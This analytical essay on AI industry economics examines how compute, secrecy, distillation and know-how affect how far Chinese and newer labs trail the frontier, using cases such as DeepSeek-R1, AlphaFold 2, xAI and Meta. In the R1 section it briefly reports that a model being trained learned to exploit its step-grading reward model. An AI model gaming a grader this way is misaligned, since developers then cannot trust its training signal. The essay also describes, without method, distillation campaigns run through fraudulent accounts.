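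So a single discovery takes little computing power, even for a follower, but the search that produces it can take a lot. Barnett's figures undermine the idea that Chinese labs lack the computing power to discover anything, but are consistent with Liang's complaint that his researchers get too few tries.

The catalogue also omits closed models and everything after pre-training. Reasoning methods came from that later stage, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much computing power it took to find the one behind o1.

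### When small tests mislead

Followers could try many more methods if results on small models were a reliable guide to large ones, and for most methods they seem to be. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that removed components from a small modern Transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the components had each saved less than half the compute. Undoing four of the changes made since 2017 barely changed how fast the model improved with scale, which suggests that a lab could have judged those changes by testing them on small models.

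The two big exceptions were the move from the LSTM to the Transformer and the switch to the Chinchilla scaling laws. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that 2023 algorithms were 3,360 times as efficient as an LSTM at that year's typical training budget. They estimate that these two changes produced 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. At a training budget of 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain could have been only about 20-fold. They argue that such methods are therefore harder to discover when compute is scarce.

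Labs that followed OpenAI's earlier scaling laws would have used too little data, partly because OpenAI had worked the laws out on small models. DeepMind's corrected version, the Chinchilla laws, took about 10²³ operations to develop by Barnett's count, the most computing power of the 22 pre-2023 innovations he examined.

But the Transformer counts against this argument. Its inventors used 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight chips, and it already beat its rivals at that scale. A method can help far more at large scale and still take little computing power to find, as long as it helps a little in small tests. The estimate of 3,360 is also an extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters to training runs many thousands of times larger.

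Methods that hurt small models are the ones a poor lab would miss. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested several changes to a GPT-2-style model at two sizes. In the table, a figure above 1 means that the change saved compute and a figure below 1 means that it wasted some:

| Change | About 50 million parameters | About 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
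| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The last two plus FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |

A lab that stopped at the smaller size would have rejected both attention methods. Sparse attention may have been better than its 0.96 suggests, since at the larger size it finished with a clearly lower error than the unmodified model. The small test also overstated the benefit of other changes. Sanderson and colleagues class layer normalisation and rotary embeddings as helping at every scale, but the combined gain from the two fell by nearly half when the model roughly doubled in size.

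Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both models are tiny. If the pattern holds, though, a leader's most valuable secrets are the methods that look bad in small tests but work in large ones. A follower would have to pay for many large tests to find them.

### Whether more researchers can replace chips

A lab short of chips might still keep up by hiring more people, who could design better experiments and drop bad ideas sooner. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well this works at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

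They estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, written σ. If σ is zero, research needs the two in fixed proportions, and extra people are useless without extra chips. If σ is above 1, people can replace chips fairly well. Here is what that means for a follower with a twentieth of the leader's research compute, assuming for illustration that compute and people matter equally at the leading lab:

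| σ | Follower's research effort with the same staff | Staff needed to match the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 41% of the leader's | 2.7 times as many |
| 1 | 22% | 20 times as many |
| 0 | 5% | no number is enough |

Whitfill and Wu got both extremes from the same 27 observations. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries over the period, and labs bought far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this implies that computing power and employees are good substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58. But frontier models also grew, so an experiment at close to frontier size became more expensive even as computing power got cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw computing power, they estimated σ at −0.10, which is impossible in their model but not statistically different from zero.

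Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every lab in every year. Denain and Wu's figures imply that OpenAI spent about nine times as much outside its final training runs in 2024 as on them. The two ratios may define training differently, but any fixed ratio is a problem for the second estimate. It implies that every lab always had enough compute to run the same number of frontier-size experiments, when the estimate is meant to measure the effect of differences in that number. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge this problem.

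How labs spend their money may be a better clue. Epoch AI estimates that a junior researcher earns $100,000 to $200,000 a year at DeepSeek, against about $350,000 at OpenAI or Anthropic. If 2.7 times as many researchers could make up for a twentyfold shortage of chips, DeepSeek could hire them for roughly what its rivals pay their smaller staff. According to The Low Down, Liang told investors that China's AI talent shortage was already easing, yet he wanted to spend the new money on chips. That suggests he doesn't think more researchers are a good replacement for chips. But he also needs chips for training and serving models, and that may be why he wanted them.

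If σ were near zero, Chinese labs' own research would move at a small fraction of the American pace. They could then have kept a steady lag since 2023 only by getting most of their progress from the leaders, which would count against the view that they rely mainly on their own ideas.

The question was still open in autumn 2026. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists experiment compute as a possible bottleneck, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves a full account of compute's roles in research to later work. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that AI did no research before 2025. When AI systems do some of the research, a lab needs chips to expand its research staff as well as to run experiments, and hiring people becomes a less useful way around a chip shortage.

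### Latent attention and the case for scarcity

Lin and others think that a shortage of chips can make researchers more efficient. Epoch AI says a poor lab also has more reason to try a risky idea that might save a lot of compute, while a leader with much larger training runs loses more if the idea fails. Liang told investors that American labs don't develop the ability to cut costs because they don't have to. This is nearly the opposite of his claim about talent, although researchers could plausibly learn thrift from a shortage while missing out on experience with large models.

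The usual example is DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention. A language model writes one token at a time and compares each new token with all the earlier ones. To avoid repeating work, it stores two lists of numbers for every earlier token. The key helps determine how relevant that token is, and the value carries its content. A standard Transformer makes these comparisons in many parallel "heads" and stores a separate key and value for each. With long texts and many users, this key-value cache fills the chips' memory, and moving it takes longer than the arithmetic.

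Multi-query attention, which the Google researcher Noam Shazeer published in 2019, makes all the heads share one key and one value. In his tests it cut the time to generate a token from 46 microseconds to 3.8, with a slight loss of quality. DeepSeek's method stores one short list of numbers per token, called the "latent", and reconstructs each head's keys and values from it. This makes the cache much smaller while still letting the heads differ from one another.

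According to the Chinese interviewers whose article ChinaTalk translated, the method uses 5 to 13% as much memory as the standard design, so the same chips can hold 8 to 20 times as much text. DeepSeek charged 1 yuan per million tokens for the first model that used it, about a seventh of the cost of running Meta's Llama 3 70B. Some of that saving came from the model's mixture-of-experts design. The method mainly makes a model cheaper to run, which frees chips for other work. It probably also helps with reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate a lot of text during training.

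Barnett estimates that the experiments behind latent attention took 1.56 × 10²³ operations, the third-highest figure in his catalogue. DeepSeek's 10,000 A100s could do that work in two to four days. Even if the failed attempts took ten times as much computing, the whole search would have occupied the cluster for two to six weeks. The team needed months, so people's time was probably a bigger obstacle than chips. A lack of confidence may have been another obstacle. One AI researcher told the interviewers that most companies would have rejected the idea at the planning stage, because hardly anyone had successfully changed the attention mechanism.

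This is good evidence that a follower can make an important discovery with the chips it has, but weaker evidence that scarcity led to the discovery. Liang said DeepSeek studied new designs to get stronger models out of limited resources. But Google, which had plenty of chips, had been working on the same problem since 2019 and published another solution, grouped-query attention, in 2023. If scarcity were the main cause, a Chinese start-up with fewer chips than DeepSeek should have made the discovery first, but most Chinese companies at the time were copying the design of Meta's Llama.

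## How long followers took to match undisclosed methods

OpenAI did not disclose the design of GPT-4 in 2023 or how it made o1, but o1 is a better test of how long secrecy delays followers because it was a new kind of model announced on a known date. Four months after the announcement, DeepSeek matched most of o1's scores and published its own method.

### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 in *Learning to reason with LLMs*. It disclosed that o1 had learned through large-scale reinforcement learning to write a "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Two graphs showed o1's accuracy on AIME, an American high-school mathematics exam, rising steadily with more training and with more time spent on each answer. o1 scored 74%, against 9% for GPT-4o. OpenAI also published a few complete chains of thought.

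OpenAI did not disclose o1's training algorithm, data, reward method, size or compute. Users saw only a summary of each chain of thought. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the programmer Willison complained that developers had to pay for the hidden text without seeing it. OpenAI's reasons for hiding it included "competitive advantage", user experience and a wish to monitor the model's unedited reasoning.

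Even so, a rival learned a lot from the announcement. The lab in the earlier example, with ten plausible methods and enough chips to test one every ten days, needs 55 days on average to find the method that works. An announcement that rules out seven of the ten cuts that average to 20 days.

### What DeepSeek had to work out

DeepSeek showed a preview of R1 in November 2024 and released the model on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's announcement. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek built it.

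They already had the algorithm, GRPO, which DeepSeek had published in early 2024. For each question, the model writes a group of 16 answers, and a simple program checks whether each final answer is right. Each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right one scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like the right ones. A second reward, for formatting the answer properly, works the same way. Without being shown how to reason, the model improved its AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps.

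DeepSeek had first tried two more elaborate ideas that failed, and a tip from OpenAI could have saved it both attempts. One was to train a second model to grade each step of the reasoning, an approach that OpenAI's researchers had helped to develop in public. It was hard to define a step or to judge whether one was correct, and the model learned to exploit the grader. The other was tree search, the technique behind the Go program AlphaGo, but a language model has far too many possible next words to search.

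The choice of starting model mattered too. Reinforcement learning produced no meaningful gain on AIME with a 7-billion-parameter model or a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, but it worked with models of 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters. A lab that could afford only the small tests might have dropped the right method, a danger for poor labs that Sanderson and colleagues' experiments also suggested. But Guo and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter model already specialised in mathematics reached 22.3% on AIME with reinforcement learning, against 7.9% for its conventionally trained version. A poor lab could therefore have found the method by starting with a small model specialised in mathematics.

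That smaller experiment may also show that DeepSeek didn't need OpenAI's example. The starting model came out in August 2024, before o1's release, so it can't have picked up o1's reasoning from the web. The paper is unclear about whether DeepSeek also ran the experiment before o1's release. If it did, the two labs were working on the same idea independently, and the 130 days measure how far behind DeepSeek was rather than how long it took to copy o1.

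R1 didn't match o1 on everything. According to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, o1 scored higher on 6 of the 11 tests for which DeepSeek published both models' results, and was probably a little better overall, since labs tend to publish results that make their own models look good. R1 also couldn't use tools such as search engines. It was only slightly better than DeepSeek-V3 at software engineering, because each program took so long to test that DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on such tasks.

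### What the delay measures

Four months was a short lag for the time. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average from 2023 to 2025, and Epoch AI put DeepSeek about six months behind the American labs in software efficiency when R1 came out. If a hidden method had delayed DeepSeek for longer than its ordinary handicaps did, the lag should have been longer than usual.

The lag could also be counted from an earlier date. By Buck's account, OpenAI had an early version of its reasoning method in November 2023, 14 months before R1. For the first ten of those months, outsiders had only rumours. Hiding that a method exists may therefore delay followers more than hiding how it works. Ten months is an upper limit on that delay, because OpenAI was still turning the method into a product, and a rival that had known about it would have needed time to do the same.

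Release dates can also make a follower look slower than it was. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced a reasoning model within about two weeks of the o1 announcement, but Anthropic didn't release its first one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, until five months after the announcement. If the rumour is true, working out the method accounted for little of that delay.

### How much compute the two models took

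Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and o1 about 4 × 10²⁵, which it calls a "speculative guesstimate". It assumed that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and added relatively little compute.

The tenfold difference therefore comes almost entirely from the base models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, and is not evidence that DeepSeek found a way to teach reasoning with less compute. In Epoch AI's breakdown, pre-training accounts for about 3 × 10²⁴ of R1's operations and the main round of reinforcement learning for 6 × 10²³.

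Even the second figure is probably much too high. Epoch AI had to guess the batch size and assumed that the model wrote about 524 million answers during that round. DeepSeek later disclosed that the round had 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or 5.3 million answers in total. If Epoch AI's other assumptions hold, the round took about 6 × 10²¹ operations, or 0.2% of the number used in pre-training.

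The dollar cost fell too, though by less. Epoch AI had guessed $1 million for everything after pre-training. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* gives DeepSeek's own figure, $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model. Neither figure includes the failed attempts.

Any lab that already had a model as good as DeepSeek-V3 could afford to train it to reason, but few labs had one. Epoch AI thinks most of the difficulty was in building the base model, which DeepSeek had spent 2024 doing.

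### AlphaFold 2 and Claude Opus 4.6

A similar race took place in biology after Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won a protein structure prediction contest by a wide margin in November 2020. Outsiders knew the outline of its design: it took in aligned sequences of related proteins, used attention, and went from sequence to structure in one trained system. DeepMind hadn't yet published the exact architecture, loss functions or training tricks.

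A small academic team built RoseTTAFold from DeepMind's outline of AlphaFold 2 and published it on 15 July 2021. It scored 80.3% on a measure of structural similarity, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, according to Epoch AI, which read the numbers off a chart. DeepMind published its full method the same day, so nobody knows how long the team would have needed to close the gap without it.

CAISI's tests provide the clearest dates for coding and agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves). In those tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had caught up with Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older, in offensive computer security but not in programming.

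| Skill | Leader | Withheld | Follower | Lag | Training operations, leader and follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | Exact architecture, error measures, training tricks | RoseTTAFold, July 2021 | 7.5 months, and not fully matched | 3 × 10²¹ and 1.4 × 10²¹ |
| Reasoning | o1, September 2024 | Algorithm, rewards, data, most chains of thought | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4.3 months | 4 × 10²⁵ (speculative) and 4 × 10²⁴ |
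| Computer security | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Training method | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months | Unknown |
| Programming | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Training method | GLM-5.2, not matched by June 2026 | More than 4 months | Unknown |

The 2026 rows are less informative about secrecy than the others. Anthropic never announced a single new method behind Opus 4.6, so the lag reflects both whatever Anthropic withheld and Z.ai's shortage of chips. R1 had also fallen short in programming 17 months earlier, and DeepSeek blamed slow testing, which is partly a compute problem.

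### The secrets that nobody matched

Cases like these understate how long secrets last, because a secret enters the record only when somebody matches it. Suppose leading labs made ten discoveries two years ago, and followers have matched four of them, after five months on average. Counting the other six at the 24 months they have lasted so far raises the average to more than 16 months, and it will keep rising as long as any remain unmatched.

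No one knows how many undisclosed methods remain unmatched. The best public candidate is whatever method produced Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which no Chinese model had matched when scaling01 projected a wait of nearly nine months, but Mythos may simply have taken more compute. Small improvements are even harder to count, because outsiders never learn that they exist. The observed lag between models puts some limit on the combined effect of unmatched methods, since a follower that lacked many important ones would be further behind.

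A follower can also end a method's secrecy for everyone by publishing it. Once DeepSeek had published its work on R1, other labs no longer had to work out what OpenAI had done. Huan Sun, a computer scientist at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that almost all work in 2025 on reinforcement learning for language models might have been inspired by R1 "one way or another".

### How methods get out

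Public research and the knowledge that o1's approach worked both helped DeepSeek match o1. DeepSeek had its own published algorithm, earlier papers on chains of thought, and OpenAI's graphs as evidence that the approach would keep improving with scale. AlphaFold 2's methods spread in much the same way, through a striking result and an outline of the design.

Staff moves are harder to trace. Epoch AI notes that researchers have moved from OpenAI to the French lab Mistral AI, but that many move to labs with more compute. Neither DeepSeek's paper nor Epoch AI's account of RoseTTAFold mentions a recruit from the leading lab, though a lab would be unlikely to publicize one.

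A follower can also learn from the product itself, by distillation.

### How distillation works

Distillation originally meant training a "student" model to reproduce the probabilities that a stronger "teacher" model assigns to every possible next word. A follower using a rival's product usually sees only the finished text, so it collects the teacher's answers, throws out the bad ones and trains its own model on the rest.

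Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek tested this by training smaller models on about 800,000 worked answers, most of them generated with a version of the company's own R1 model. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME after this training, but only 47.0% when it was instead trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning without a teacher. The answers came to about 4.3 billion tokens. One training pass through them takes a model of that size about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, a four-thousandth of the number used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3.

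A lab has reason to hide its model's chains of thought, because a modest number of them can turn an ordinary model into a good reasoner. But hiding them gives only partial protection. By November 2024, two months after OpenAI announced o1, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University had selected about 5,000 of its answers and used them to build training examples for a Qwen model. Reuters found the case when it reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026).

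The compute that distillation saves depends on the skill. DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen models. Epoch AI estimates that on GPQA Diamond these models matched others with several times their pre-training compute, and that on a set of mathematics problems they matched others with over a hundred times as much. Savings on a single test can mislead, so Epoch AI also looked for models that had kept a broad range of skills. The open model Olmo 3 beat its best open rivals of the same size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of how it was trained. OpenAI's "mini" models, distilled from larger ones, plausibly have several times fewer parameters and do only slightly worse on many tests. Epoch AI based its guess of a several-fold saving on these cases.

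### Where distillation fails

A small student model can't hold all of its teacher model's knowledge. DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME and 62.1% on GPQA Diamond, while the version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9% and 33.8%. Distilled models may also do well on the tests their makers targeted but worse on other tasks, especially recalling facts.

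The method also depends on the leader selling its best model.

A follower that wants a model to reason well in many settings still has to do its own reinforcement learning, because a model learns some things only from its own mistakes. That takes chips, and practice environments where the model can try a task and a program can check the result. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

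### The accusations

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). The third column below assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure Epoch AI takes from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert.

| Lab | Exchanges | Rough number of tokens | Main targets |
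|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 34 billion | Agents, tool use, coding |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion | Coding agents, tool use |

DeepSeek's alleged requests to Claude fit the gaps in R1. DeepSeek had found it hard to use reinforcement learning on tasks such as writing, where no simple program can mark the answer. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek later had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, which would supply the missing marks. DeepSeek also reportedly asked Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind finished answers, which got around hidden chains of thought.

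MiniMax was still collecting data when Anthropic released a new model. Within 24 hours, MiniMax had redirected almost half its traffic to that model. A follower that copies this way can start collecting data from a leader's new model within a day of its release, but it still has to train on that data.

OpenAI and Google reported similar attacks that month. One attack on Google's Gemini involved 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. In April, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios made a similar accusation. He said the campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). But he also said the copies lack the originals' full capabilities, as the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting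 industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports.

In September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three companies Anthropic had named. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of how these companies develop models, and said it had made development significantly faster and cheaper.

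The agencies' account of R1 is weak. They say DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but at least eight of the twelve came out after R1. One, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out only in late September 2025. The list doesn't include o1, the model DeepSeek was trying to match. DeepSeek updated both its models during 2025, so the agencies may have meant the later versions, but then the list can't explain how DeepSeek caught up in January.

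DeepSeek told the reviewers of its paper that R1 hadn't learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but it conceded that the web pages used to train the base model contained many answers written by those models. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the reviewers, told Scientific American that he couldn't be completely sure R1 hadn't been trained on such examples, but that other labs' replications suggested DeepSeek's recipe was good enough without them.

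The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because they say it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. At o1's price of $60 per million tokens, 4.3 billion tokens would have cost about $260,000, which adds less than 5% to the published figure. Their objection makes more sense if the "true cost" includes what the American labs spent to build the teacher model.

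The case against Moonshot looks stronger. The agencies say the company used a significant amount of data taken from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Of the main Chinese models released in mid-2026, Kimi K3 had the shortest lag.

### How much of the gap distillation closed

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying it was one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. AsiaOne's November 2026 text of the Reuters report gives no figures from either side.

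Anthropic's counts give some support to the two people's view. MiniMax held almost 90 times as many exchanges with Claude as DeepSeek did, yet DeepSeek built one of the strongest Chinese models of 2026. Access to a teacher model evidently isn't enough without a good base model and the chips to train it. But Anthropic could count only exchanges from the accounts it caught on its own service.

Both sides have interests at stake. Anthropic supports export controls and argues that followers' progress doesn't show the controls have failed, because much of it came from American models. Chinese developers would rather credit their own engineering. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reported that prominent American developers were also building products on Chinese open models.

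### Whether copying can make up for a tenfold shortage

In April 2026, Epoch AI asked whether a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute could keep up with them by inventing better methods, by reproducing the leaders' methods, or by training on their models' outputs. It counted only gains that help the smaller lab more than they help the leaders.

Epoch AI thinks invention fails that test. The Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI or Google, and Epoch AI thinks richer labs are more likely than poorer ones to make the next discovery.

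Reproducing leaders' methods helps followers, but leaders can copy followers too. Epoch AI also cites an economic study in which a 10% rise in research spending by other firms working on similar technology raised a firm's market value by 2 to 3%. That isn't directly comparable with compute, but the effect doesn't seem large enough to cancel a tenfold gap.

Training on the leaders' outputs was the most promising route, because it clearly favours the lab that is behind. Epoch AI still concluded that the three routes together probably can't offset a tenfold shortage of compute, though it didn't rule this out if there were another breakthrough as large as reasoning models.

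The lags measured in 2026 fit that judgement. If distillation is worth a factor of three in compute, it reduces a tenfold gap to 3.3-fold, which leaves a follower 3.7 to 5.3 months behind at the growth rates used earlier. Liang's twentyfold gap shrinks to 6.7-fold, or 5.8 to 8.4 months. The main Chinese models of mid-2026 trailed by 4.4 to 8.6 months, so compute and distillation could account for nearly all of their lag, leaving little to be explained by methods that the leaders still keep secret. But the factor of three is a guess. If distillation is worth more, undisclosed methods could be setting followers back several months, which distillation then makes up.

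## Labs with plenty of chips but less know-how

If a shortage of chips holds followers back, a newcomer with plenty of chips should soon reach the top, and an established lab with plenty should stay there. These predictions can be tested on Elon Musk's xAI and Facebook's owner, Meta, but not on Chinese labs, which are short of chips. Both xAI and Meta have owned many times more chips than DeepSeek, yet both have spent long stretches behind the leaders.

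### xAI

Musk announced xAI in July 2023. Most of its founding team had worked at OpenAI, Google or DeepMind, so xAI had more know-how than a true beginner. In 2024 it built Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, that started with 100,000 Nvidia chips. It released Grok 4 in July 2025. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’ as the AI Race Heats Up* reported that the evaluator Artificial Analysis ranked the model first on its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests.

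xAI went from nothing to first place in two years, which is good evidence that chips matter. Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size, as one would expect if xAI was making up for weaker methods with more compute.

But xAI didn't stay first. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a copy of the ranking from 7 June 2026, puts Grok 4.3 twelfth, with 53.2 points against 61.4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Models from the Chinese companies Alibaba, MiniMax and Xiaomi scored higher than Grok. MiniMax spent about $141 million on research and training compute in the year to September 2025. Anthropic has agreed to pay almost nine times that amount every month to rent chips that Musk bought for xAI.

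Anthropic signed that lease in May 2026 with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which had absorbed xAI. According to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for more than 220,000 chips, though either side can leave with 90 days' notice. The deal initially covered all of the first Colossus and later added part of Colossus 2.

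A lab that trails its rivals because it lacks chips wouldn't rent chips to them, but there are less damning explanations for xAI's rental than a lack of know-how. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reported that the first Colossus contained several types of chip, which made it poorly suited to training a large model. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, said in Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) that Grok had never attracted enough users to use its full capacity. So xAI may have had more chips than it needed for serving Grok, and fewer good ones for training than its total chip count suggests.

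It doesn't seem to have been very short of those either. 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, says that Colossus 2 was training seven models at once in April 2026, the largest with 10 trillion parameters.

The lease also shows that Anthropic, which had the better models, wanted more chips. The other company had chips but weaker models, and it leased the chips to Anthropic, which could earn more from them.

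xAI recovered quickly over the summer. Grok 4.5 came out on 8 July and scored 16 points more than Grok 4.3, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Grok 4.6 followed in August and drew level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, then about a month old, leaving only Anthropic ahead (Artificial Analysis (2026) gives the scores). More chips may have helped, but xAI had also found a new source of know-how and data. Grok 4.5 was the first model it trained with Cursor, the maker of a popular programming tool, as Moon (2026), in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, reported. SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion.

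Musk predicted in August that the next version would beat every existing model. *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), published by SpaceXAI, as xAI has been called since the merger, gives the company's own results for that version. Grok 4.7 had a larger base model and a longer run of reinforcement learning than Grok 4.6. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on legal work, 19.6% to 6.7%, but lost on a test of long command-line tasks, 38.0% to 57.9%.

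By November Musk had conceded that Grok 4.8 wouldn't be as good as Claude Opus 5.5, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). He thought Grok 5 might overtake Opus 5.5 within months. He had planned to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026, but it still hadn't appeared in early December.

Musk attributed the slow progress mostly to software and training data rather than chips. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reports that xAI had replaced its software for reinforcement learning and for running models, and had extensively revised the examples it uses to fine-tune them. 凤凰网 reports that the software rewrite, which also covered training, took six to eight months. xAI had the chips but still needed time to build this engineering know-how.

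### Meta

Meta had plenty of chips before its worst failure, Llama 4. Its CEO, Mark Zuckerberg, said in January 2024 that Meta would own about 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of that year. Llama 4 came out in April 2025 and disappointed almost everyone. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) scores the two Llama 4 models at 18 and 13, and Meta's next model, released a year later, at 52.

Part of that jump came from training the model to reason at length before answering, which Muse Spark does and the Llama 4 models didn't. DeepSeek had published a working recipe for this training in January 2025, less than three months before Llama 4 came out. That was probably too late for Meta to rebuild its release around it, but the case shows that a lab can have both the chips and the published method and still be late.

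After Llama 4, Zuckerberg put $14.3 billion into Scale AI, which supplies annotated training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run Meta's AI work. He also recruited heavily from other labs. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) dates the start of the "ground-up overhaul" to August 2025, about eight months before Muse Spark.

LabIndex's *Muse Spark*, a less reliable source, says Meta's new model family matched the larger Llama 4 model with a tenth of the compute. Epoch AI's best guess is that software efficiency grows about tenfold a year across the whole field, and a year had passed since Llama 4. Most of Meta's gain may therefore have come from progress that other labs also made, rather than from its new people.

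The table compares both companies with the best model on the Artificial Analysis index at each date. Artificial Analysis revised the index several times in 2026, which lowered Muse Spark's score from 52 to 43, so only the gaps within a row are meaningful.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Best score then | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Muse Spark (Meta) | 52 | 57 | 5 |
| June | Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 53 | 61 | 8 |
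| July | Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 54 | 60 | 6 |
| July | Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 51 | 60 | 9 |
| August | Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 61 | 63 | 2 |
| October | Muse Wonder Full (Meta) | 56 | 58 | 2 |

Even the gaps between models depend on the benchmark version. Grok 4.3 trailed Claude Opus 4.8 by 8 points in June, but would have trailed it by 18 on the version used a month later.

The July results are the most useful for comparing chips with know-how. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) found Meta's model level with GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released about four months earlier. If Meta had as much compute as OpenAI, then under the lag formula the whole delay came from lower efficiency, and a four-month lag means Meta was about 2.5 to 3.7 times less efficient. This is similar to the efficiency gap between OpenAI and DeepSeek in Mertens and colleagues' regressions.

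Muse Spark 1.1 was also level with GLM-5.2, from the much poorer Z.ai. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out a week later and scored 57, ahead of both Meta and xAI, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). Distillation may have helped Moonshot, but Meta and xAI had hired the best experts in the industry to learn from.

Meta then nearly closed the gap. It trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, a data centre with roughly a gigawatt of power, more than three times the 300 megawatts of the first Colossus. Chen (2026) reported in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* that the stronger version scored 56, two points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and three ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

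When Muse Wonder Full and an earlier Meta model scored equally on the kinds of task Meta had trained them for, Muse Wonder Full did better on tasks Meta had not trained them for. Meta attributes this to a larger and stronger base model. Meta chose the tasks itself, but it makes sense that its extra chips began to help once it had repaired its methods.

At least one Meta employee was less sure that the company had caught up. In August, before Muse Wonder, the employee said in Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) that Meta still felt behind the frontier labs in both model performance and development.

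### Start-ups with know-how and fewer chips

Anthropic is the best example of a company that started with more know-how than chips. Senior OpenAI staff, several of whom had worked on GPT-3 and the early scaling laws, founded it in 2021. They had far less compute than OpenAI or Google. In August 2026, Anthropic held the top two places on the Artificial Analysis index.

Anthropic had stopped being poor long before then, however. Investors and cloud companies provided chips because of its founders' know-how, and it now pays SpaceX $15 billion a year for more. Its rise therefore shows that people with enough know-how can get chips in the United States, not that know-how can replace chips. A Chinese lab with equally good researchers would face export controls.

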